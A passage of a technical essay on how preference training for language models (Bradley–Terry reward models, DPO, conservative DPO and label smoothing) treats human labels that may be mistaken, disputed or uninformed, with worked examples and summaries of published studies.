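# How much should training treat human judgments as ground truth?

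## How training uses a human label

Developers train large language models in part on human judgments. Often, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like that one. People sometimes pick wrongly, but ordinary training treats every recorded choice as correct. Researchers have devised techniques that allow for mistakes, and the techniques differ mostly in what they assume about how people err.

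*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, sets up its notation with a typical example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and it is good to check recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was factually correct, since Zuma had resigned in 2018.

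The training run receives a *preference label*, a record that a person chose one of two responses to the same prompt. The label omits the reason for the choice and usually the strength of the preference. This participant may have known the president's name, or may just have liked the longer and more careful reply, and the label would be the same. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, describes how Anthropic's early work on assistants collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced each rating to a binary signal for training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the other, so one of two false answers about South Africa would still have been chosen.

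### From a choice to a score

To learn from a human choice, training needs a number that measures how badly the model's current prediction fits that choice. The model usually makes this prediction by scoring the responses. A *reward model* is trained on preference labels to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number as the score. Developers generally build one by adding a small final layer to a language model to produce the score. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the main model.

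The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank teams and products from pairwise contests, turns two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(d), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The *margin* d is the model's score for one response minus its score for the other. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one.

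Bradley–Terry allows for disagreement, and it predicts a near-even split when two responses are almost equally good. As the gap in quality grows, the predicted chance of choosing the worse response shrinks toward zero, so the model cannot account for mistakes that persist when the gap is large.

Training compares the prediction with the label through a *cross-entropy* loss. Let y be the target, equal to 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The loss is

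−y log σ(d) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(d)).

When the person chose A, the second term vanishes, leaving −log σ(d). Minimising the sum of these losses over a dataset finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this loss to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They gave the chosen clip a target probability of 1, gave each clip 0.5 when the person saw no difference, and dropped pairs the person could not compare.

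A few values give a feel for the loss.

| Margin for A (d) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.305 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 |

OpenAI applied the method to language models at scale in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model.

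### Direct preference optimization

Once a reward model exists, the older method uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps it close to a *reference model*, normally a copy of the language model from before this stage, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preference labels, a method called DPO.

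The derivation is short. Write π(y) for the probability that the language model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. For any scores r, the language model that best trades off score against drift is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response. But solving the equation for the score gives

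r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z,

and Bradley–Terry only needs the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the margin becomes

d = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

The loss is still −log σ(d), but the language model now serves as its own reward model. A response scores higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the reference model.

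When training starts from the reference model, d is 0 for every pair and every predicted preference is one half. If β is 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, for the prediction to reach 0.9. This factor accumulates over all the words in a long response, so the change per word can be modest, but the total gives an idea of how much a single label can change the model.

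DPO remains standard. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one of the three methods that modern recipes typically combine. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) follows the research institute Ai2's recipe for its small open model OLMo 2 1B, which runs DPO once through 378,301 preference pairs. Many teams have another AI model, rather than a person, choose the preferred response in each pair, and the loss is the same either way. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

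### Why the loss treats the label as certain

The third column of the table never reaches zero. If a pair has only one label, favouring A, then raising the margin from 2.2 to 5 lowers the loss, and raising it from 5 to 10 lowers it again, so no finite margin minimises the loss. Training on that label alone pushes the model toward predicting that everyone would always choose A.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B in the data, Bradley–Terry requires an infinite gap in score, and the best model under the DPO objective gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty that should keep the model near its reference therefore stops working when the labels are unanimous. A few labels can easily be unanimous even when people disagree. In the paper's example,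 people truly prefer A 80% of the time. Three independent labels will all favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with only one label the data always look unanimous.

Often only one person labels an item. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation (Jha 2026, *Whose Gold?*), so no second participant judged the South African answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, so it could use only a small part of one of its datasets, where most comparisons had a single labeler. When two people do label the same item, they often disagree. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In MultiPref, which has two expert labels per comparison and a scale that allows ties, Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items.

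It would be wrong to conclude that every margin runs off to infinity in practice. A model does not learn each pair separately. It uses the same parameters for all of them, and if it cannot tell two comparisons apart, a label for A on one and a label for B on the other pull against each other. The size of each pull is easy to work out. A label for A pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(d), and a label for B pushes it down with a force of σ(d). If a fraction q of the labels on similar comparisons favour A, the forces balance when

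q (1 − σ(d)) = (1 − q) σ(d), which means σ(d) = q.

If the model has plenty of data and doesn't memorise individual pairs, its predicted preference settles at the share of labels that favour A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues likewise state that a reward model's prediction converges on the true preference probability as the dataset grows, provided Bradley–Terry holds. Problems arise when the model has enough capacity to tell the pairs apart and trains long enough to fit each one.

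The same forces explain why a wrong label can do a lot of damage. Suppose the model already gives the better response in a pair a probability of 0.9. A correct label pushes with a force of 0.1, while a mistaken one pushes the other way with a force of 0.9, as much as nine correct labels. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to weight examples this way, with the largest updates where the model's ordering disagrees with the label, and they report that a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weighting is sensible if the labels are right, but wrong labels cause the largest updates on pairs the model had ordered correctly.

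Developers limit the problem mainly by stopping training early. Lambert says the most common practice is to train reward models for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. When OpenAI shuffled all of InstructGPT's pairs together, the reward model overfitted even within one pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that the older method has some accidental protection, because reward models in practice stop well short of the infinite scores that would fit the data best, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. These practices are useful, but they limit the influence of every label, right or wrong, and don't estimate how often people err.

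### Putting mistakes into the equation

Such an estimate needs three quantities. The *clean preference probability*, p, is the probability that a person would choose response A if annotators made no mistakes. It can be strictly between 0 and 1 because people may differ in taste without anyone being wrong (where taste ends and error begins is a separate question). The *flip rate*, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. The *observed preference probability*, q, is the probability that the recorded label favours A, mistakes included.

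A label can favour A in two ways: the correct label was A and no flip occurred, or the correct label was B and a flip did occur. Adding the two chances gives

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This is the standard model of random label noise. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply it to preference labels in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assume one flip rate, below one half, for the whole dataset. Their theory also assumes that the developer knows this rate, but in practice they choose it by trying several values on held-out data.

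Suppose p = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and there are 100 labels. Without mistakes, 90 would favour A and 10 would favour B. Flips turn 18 of the 90 into labels for B and 2 of the 10 into labels for A. The developer sees 74 labels for A and 26 for B, so q = 0.74.

Ordinary training on many such comparisons gives a predicted preference of 0.74 and a margin of about 1.05, whereas the clean labels would have given 0.9 and 2.2. The ordering is right, but the margin is less than half of what it should be. Under DPO with β at 0.1, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of about 35,000 instead of 3.5 billion. If a model instead memorises its labels, then given 100 separate pairs of this kind with one label each, it becomes nearly certain that A is better on 74 of them and that B is better on the other 26.

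Mistakes of this sort also limit how high q can go. Even if everyone would choose A on reflection, so that p = 1, only 80% of the labels will favour A when ε is 0.2. Christiano and colleagues set a similar limit in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero however far apart the two options are. A random answer is wrong half the time, so their assumption corresponds to a flip rate of 0.05.

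Different combinations of p and ε can give the same observed share, and most of the disagreement between methods goes back to this. An observed share of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2, p = 0.8 with ε = 0.1, or p = 0.74 with no mistakes. The developer cannot tell these cases apart using only the share of labels for A, however many labels are collected. Separating them requires a check against trusted answers, a record of who labelled what, or an assumption. It is therefore worth asking what kind of error each method assumes, and what the trained model does if people err in some other way.

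Ordinary training assumes that ε is 0. If people flip their labels at random, at the same rate everywhere and less than half the time, this assumption is false but does fairly little harm, at least for a model that does not memorise: the margins shrink, but the better response still comes out ahead. Errors that cluster can reverse the preference. Suppose a popular misconception misleads most annotators on one kind of question, so that the flip rate there is 0.7. With p still at 0.9, q falls to 0.34. The model then learns to prefer the worse response, and more labels from the same people only make the estimate of 0.34 more precise.

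## Which labels count as mistakes

A flip rate only makes sense where a correct label exists. People pick the less popular response for several reasons, and some comparisons have no correct label.

### Five cases

A *slip* is a label that the annotator would retract, for example because they misread a response or clicked on the wrong one. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, built a dataset around this idea for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a short reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons without names attached and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own reason. In one item, annotators had to decide whether newspaper inserts "can cost as much as $5" follows from a statement that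 they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator answered that it does, and later rejected that answer.

Annotators upheld 88.57% of their own reasons. The rest is a fairly direct count of retractions, though reading other people's reasons may have talked some annotators out of a defensible answer. On the newspaper item, one person withdrew a label that two of the other three thought valid. Removing the retracted labels also left plenty of disagreement, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. (The items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed.)

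In a *close call*, chance decides the label. An annotator who finds two cover letters about equally good might prefer the first today and the second tomorrow. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to stored memories about them and one without. Ten of them repeated their judgments three days later. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it much better, but only 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. The sample is small, at 75 comparisons. If a person would pick A six times out of ten, p is 0.6, and picking B is an expected outcome.

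A *forced tie* occurs when two responses are about equally good but the form has no button for "about the same", as when both correctly give the boiling point of water in one line. When people in the memory study had that button, they used it for 148 of 821 judgments. Random flips do no harm on a tie, because p = 0.5 gives q = 0.5 whatever the flip rate. But if people habitually settle ties by picking the longer response, the model learns to prefer length. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether the disagreement in forced choices reflects lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both.

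People can also differ in *taste or values*. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Readers who like detail will choose differently from readers who like brevity, and both labels are right.

Finally, a person may answer *without any settled preference*. One participant in PRISM rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help.

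Of these five, only the slip is clearly a departure from a correct label. But some wrong labels are not slips. A person who sincerely believes that Jacob Zuma is still president will choose the false answer and still defend it a month later. If most annotators share the belief, their agreement hides the error.

### Whether the label records a preference at all

The "Hello" ratings come from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human judgments) rests on three assumptions: that each person has a preference about the response, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Other researchers have mostly criticized the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first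 two, which they consider logically prior, since there is little point in choosing how to combine preferences that may not exist.

One way to classify labels is by how much signal they carry. A label carries a strong signal if it records a stable preference, a partial signal if the person formed the preference on the spot from whatever came to mind, and no signal if the person had no view and answered only because they were asked. Survey researchers have known about answers of this last kind since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's replies to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

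In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to having no preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, which the researchers sorted partly by content. They held that a greeting gives no basis for a preference, so every inconsistency on generic content went into the first group more or less by definition.

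The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. More consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, inconsistency does not average out the way random flips would. I would not rely on this too heavily, because someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the gap.

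Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They also grant that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than scoring one on an abstract scale, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences. They accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, with a probability p = 0.75 of picking A. But a person with no view has no p to estimate, so a flip rate cannot describe what went wrong with their label.

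Repeating the question does not catch every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even if each is perfectly consistent, their combined labels mix two standards.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the few who need it.

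Comparison labels omit the strength of each preference, which matters here. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty. The average user gains 3.2 units, yet 80% of the labels go against the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

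They also show that if the data cover all pairs of responses equally, Bradley–Terry training instead ranks the responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins against the others. For example, 60% of annotators might judge three responses to a question about fasting by usefulness, ranking a detailed plan first, a general overview second and a refusal last. The other 40% might judge by safety, ranking the overview first, the refusal second and the plan last. The plan wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival, for an average of 0.6. The overview wins 40% against the plan and all of them against the refusal, for an average of 0.7. The refusal averages 0.2. The trained ranking is therefore overview, plan, refusal, although nobody has mislabelled anything. Neither group holds that ranking, and it puts the overview above the plan even though most annotators prefer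 the plan.

Something similar happens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, where annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%.

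Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the predicted preference for A is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being told of it. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each spread, cut the jailbreak figure to 20.3%, or 13.4% in another version, for a loss of about two points in helpfulness accuracy. But hidden context, as they define it, includes random errors of judgment. A wide spread therefore shows that labels conflict, and leaves open whether the cause is taste, instructions or carelessness.

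### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several labels per comparison. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers did not count pairs with only ties and slight preferences, which helps explain why their MultiPref figure is lower than the 50.1% that Jha found between the dataset's two experts.

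The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements into ten overlapping categories. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24%. Annotators may miss such errors or weigh them differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error.

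The conclusion is plausible, but the method could not have found many slips. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses afterwards, and an accidental click on a much shorter answer looks the same as a preference for brevity. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected reasons from the annotators because explanations added later may not match the annotators' actual reasons.

Ordinary reward models also failed to distinguish comparisons people disagreed on from those they agreed on. Models trained on every individual label scored 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, while the best models that predicted a spread of scores reached 0.62 and 0.65. A small margin between an ordinary model's scores for two responses is therefore a poor guide to whether people disagree about them.

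### Published error rates

Papers on noisy preferences often open with a high estimate of label noise. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, report 57–76% agreement on summaries of Reddit posts and interpret this as a noise level of about 25–45%. The comparison includes human annotators, the dataset's own labels and two language models, so some of the disagreement is between people and models.

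The reading roughly equates disagreement with error. Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, two people who err independently at a rate ε would disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), because they disagree only when exactly one of them errs. Disagreement of 24% then implies a flip rate of about 14%, and disagreement of 43% implies about 31%. The flip rate could be zero if the annotators have different tastes, or higher than the formula gives if they tend to make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues themselves trace the noise to "inherent differences" in what annotators prefer, which sounds more like taste than error.

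In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an estimated noise ratio of 38.97% for HH-RLHF. This is the share of samples, 125,334 of 321,600, that an automated tool called Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab uses a classifier to predict each label without having trained on it, then flags the labels that the predictions contradict most strongly, so a flag means that a label is surprising.

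Surprising labels are often correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a tool to flag likely label errors in ten image, text and audio datasets. Human reviewers confirmed on average only 51% of the flags they checked, and just 15 of 100 for handwritten digits. Most of those tasks have a factual answer, which preference labels often lack. The tool also assumes that the chance of error depends only on an example's true category, not on how hard the example is.

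HH-RLHF poses a further problem because Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time. The 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in the training set, which suggests that each response was entered separately and labeled good if chosen and bad if rejected. But a good response can lose to a better one. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, pairs form at random, and annotators always choose the better response. A response of quality x then wins with probability x. The best guess from that response alone is that it won if x is above one half and lost otherwise. This guess is wrong a quarter of the time, even though every label is correct. The error rate approaches one half as the two responses in each pair get closer in quality.

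The other results fit this explanation. The tool flagged 47.77% of SHP, whose comparisons come from Reddit votes. It flagged between 1.44% and 6.09% of each of the three datasets where Pan and colleagues could use a separate rating for each response.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Better tools would not remove the underlying difficulty, that many combinations of p and ε fit the same observed share. The noise equation, solved for p, is

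p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For the earlier share of 0.74, ε can be anything from 0 to 0.26. One label per pair is also not enough to determine q for that pair, so the developer has to estimate q by pooling comparisons that look similar.

A constant flip rate limits q, and that limit sets a ceiling on ε. If 97% of labels favour one response on some group of comparisons, ε is at most 0.03. To turn this ceiling into an estimate, the developer must assume that some comparisons are so one-sided that p = 1. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) similarly assumes, for classifiers, that the data contain clear prototypes of each category. A fluent answer paired with gibberish might serve as a prototype for preferences. But people probably err less on such pairs than on harder ones, so the estimate would be too low for the harder ones.

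Another remedy is to collect several labels per item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites an earlier result that classification needs at least three informative labels per item. This works when all the labels are attempts at one true answer, but preferences may not have one. For example, A might be the correct or more popular choice in 90% of a group of similar comparisons, and B in the rest.

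| What produces the labels | Share of labels for A | Two people agree | Same person agrees on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, 20% random flips | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| No mistakes, stable tastes split 80/20 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| One correct answer, 20% of people firmly believe the other | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Adding annotators cannot distinguish these situations. Asking the same person again reveals random flips, but close calls would also produce inconsistent answers. In the memory study, people agreed with their earlier choices 68.0% of the time overall, which happens to match the first row. Stable tastes and firm false beliefs produce the same labels however often people are asked, so telling them apart requires checking the facts.

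## Label smoothing and the conservative preference loss

If a developer cannot tell which labels are wrong, the simplest precaution is to trust every label a little less. Label smoothing does this by changing the targets. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example of classifying a picture of a dog as dog, cat or deer. The ordinary target is 1 for dog and 0 for the other two. A smoothing rate of 0.3 takes 0.3 away from dog and spreads it evenly over all three classes, so the target becomes 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for each of the others.

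A preference label has only two classes, so a smoothing rate of 0.4 turns targets of 1 and 0 into 0.8 and 0.2. Papers on preference training usually report the smaller target, ε = 0.2, which is half the rate that the image literature would report for the same smoothing.

### From image classifiers to preferences

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing for image classification in 2016 to reduce overconfidence, which can occur even when every label is correct, rather than to account for human error. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collected the early results. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, smoothing cut the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. It did more to match confidence to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the average gap between the two fell from 0.150 to 0.024.

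Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, applied the idea to preference labels in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. If d is the margin in favour of the response that the annotator chose, the loss is

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(d)] + ε · [−log σ(−d)].

The first bracket is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and the second is the loss for the reversed label. The formula doesn't depend on DPO, and other researchers have used it to train reward models.

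Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show how this loss relates to a constant flip rate. If annotators flip their labels at a rate ε, the model's predicted probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). The exact loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. The logarithm is a concave function, so the log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs (Jensen's inequality):

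log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)] ≥ (1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d).

Negating both sides reverses the inequality and turns the right-hand side into the cDPO loss, which is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss. With ε at 0.2, the bound is tight at a margin of zero and gets steadily looser as the margin moves away from zero.

| Margin for the chosen response (d) | Ordinary loss | Exact loss with 20% flips | cDPO loss | Upward push on d under cDPO |
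|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.386 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.301 | 0.545 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.228 | 1.007 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.223 | 2.000 | −0.20 |

The exact loss levels off at 0.223, since a confident model can put any contrary label down to a flip. It never turns back up, so a single label still favours an infinite margin, though with almost no force. The cDPO loss does turn up. Its push on the margin is 1 − σ(d) − ε, which is the ordinary push minus ε, and this reaches zero when σ(d) = 1 − ε, or

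d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.2 the best margin is log 4, or 1.39. Above that, the gradient changes sign, and a label favouring a response lowers its margin. Smaller values of ε allow larger margins, 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and 4.6 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.5 the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing.

### What the finite target buys

Under DPO with β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. That is a big change, but it is where the label stops pushing. Ordinary DPO has no such point, which is why unanimous labels can override the penalty for leaving the reference model. (A different loss, IPO, also gives a finite target.)

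The limit applies only to the gap between the two responses. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that losses in this family don't constrain each response's own probability, so both probabilities can fall. A model can meet the target of a million by making the chosen response a thousand times less likely and the rejected one a billion times less likely. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Smoothing therefore reduces one kind of drift from the reference model but doesn't guarantee anything about other kinds.

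Label smoothing also makes memorised mistakes less extreme. With ε at 0.2, a model that memorises the 100 separate pairs from the running example ends up giving a probability of 0.8, instead of nearly 1, to the response each label favours. It still ranks 26 of the pairs the wrong way round.

There is some evidence from images that smoothing also leads a model to memorise fewer mistakes. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) replaced 20% of training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without smoothing predicted the random label for 17.9% of the corrupted pictures and the true class for 39.9%. At a smoothing rate of 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pictures also rose slightly. On ImageNet, with the same amount of noise, smoothing raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%.

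Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit as shrinkage. Smoothing acts much like a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for a network to fit one odd example. The best smoothing rates on the two CIFAR datasets were far above the true noise rate, so they reflected how much regularization the network needed and would have been bad estimates of how often the labels were wrong.

I expect this to help less with preferences. With 100 classes, random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the true class stays far ahead of any one of them, but a preference has only one wrong answer, which receives every error. The image experiments also mainly measured which class ranked first, whereas in DPO the size of the margin determines how far the language model moves.

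Smoothing also affects correct and mistaken labels alike, subtracting 0.2 from the push of every label at ε = 0.2. When the model already gives the better response a probability of 0.9, a mistaken label pulls the margin down with a force of 0.7 instead of 0.9, but a correct label now also pulls it down, with a force of 0.1.

### What smoothing learns from many labels

Now suppose the model sees many similar comparisons and cannot memorise them. In the running example, 74% of the recorded labels favour A. Under smoothing, each of those labels has a target of 0.8 for A, and each of the other 26% has a target of 0.2. The prediction settles at the average target:

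0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

Plain training would have given 0.74, which is closer to the clean 0.9. In general, training with the smoothed loss gives ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is the equation for random flips applied a second time. The annotators flipped 20% of the labels and the loss in effect flips another 20%, which together are equivalent to a single flip rate of 32%. Under DPO with β = 0.1, smoothed training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 375, compared with 35,000 for plain training.

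Lukasik and colleagues likewise observe that, for any number of classes, smoothing is equivalent to injecting symmetric noise. They also note that it preserves the order of the classes. A prediction therefore stays on the same side of one half, so smoothing neither overturns a correct majority nor corrects a wrong one. Where a popular misconception leaves only 34% of labels favouring the better response, the smoothed model gives that response a probability of 0.404 and still ranks the other higher.

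So the name "conservative" is accurate, but reading ε as the flip rate can mislead. A developer who believes that a fifth of the labels are wrong, and so sets ε to 0.2, gets a model that is even less sure of the right answers than one trained without any allowance for error. For two classes with symmetric noise, Wei and colleagues prove that the best smoothing rate falls as the noise rises, and becomes negative once the flip rate exceeds half the smoothing rate that would be best on clean data. Random errors have already smoothed the labels, so more smoothing adds to the problem. On several small datasets with artificial noise, positive rates did best when noise was low, and negative ones became more competitive as it rose. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report a compatible result for language models, with cDPO doing worse than plain DPO in their main tests.

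Smoothing can still be useful on noisy data. The calculation assumes plenty of data and no memorising, and smoothing helps mainly when those assumptions fail.

### The same doubt for every label

A comment in PyTorch's code for the loss describes its parameter as encoding "our uncertainty about the labels". The parameter has one value for the whole dataset, so the method treats every label as equally doubtful.

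If the labels are clean, smoothing only makes the model less accurate. With p = 0.9 and no mistakes, smoothing at ε = 0.2 trains the model toward 0.74, the same value ordinary training would give if 20% of the labels were flipped.

More likely, some labels are much more reliable than others. For example, half the prompts in a dataset might ask for help with a serious crime, with every annotator correctly preferring the refusal, while the other half are hard factual questions on which annotators pick the false answer 40% of the time. The average flip rate is 20%, so ε = 0.2 seems right. If the model fits each label separately, its target is 0.8 for all of them, and an undisputed refusal gets the same margin as a guess about an obscure date. If it pools similar comparisons, it learns 0.8 for the refusals and 0.56 for the true answers, when both should be close to 1. Without smoothing, it would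 learn 0.6 for the true answers and keep moving toward 1 for the refusals, so smoothing lowers the learned probability most where the labels are most reliable.

How much this matters for safety depends on the reference model, because the margin measures change from it. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer a hundred million times the probability of a particular refusal, a ratio that can easily build up over a few hundred words. With ε at 0.2 and β at 0.1, training reaches its target when the odds have shifted toward the refusal by a factor of a million, which leaves the harmful answer about a hundred times more probable. Lowering β allows more movement for the same margin, but it also does so for doubtful pairs.

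Müller and colleagues found a related loss of detail in image classifiers. Smoothing encourages the same gap between the right class and each wrong one in every image, which erases information about which classes resemble each other. On handwritten digits, a teacher network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but the student network that learned from it made more (0.91% against 0.74%). A reward model is also a kind of teacher, so smoothing may similarly blur the difference between a slightly better response and a far better one. The analogy is loose, though, and Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing the teacher helped the student when labels were noisy.

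### Choosing the smoothing parameter

Developers first set ε by rule of thumb. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, tried to derive it. They start from the fact that a single label is a noisy sample of how people would choose. Without smoothing, the training update is correct on average but varies a lot, since the label must come down entirely on one side. With ε at 0.5, the update is the same whichever response the person chose, so it has no variance and carries no information. The best value lies in between. If a share q of people would choose A, the expected squared error of the update is smallest at

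ε = 2q(1 − q).

This error rate is 0.5 for an even split, 0.18 when q is 0.9, and zero when everyone agrees. A second measure of the error, the smaller of q and 1 − q, is also zero for unanimous labels, so a constant ε is wrong for clear cases by either measure.

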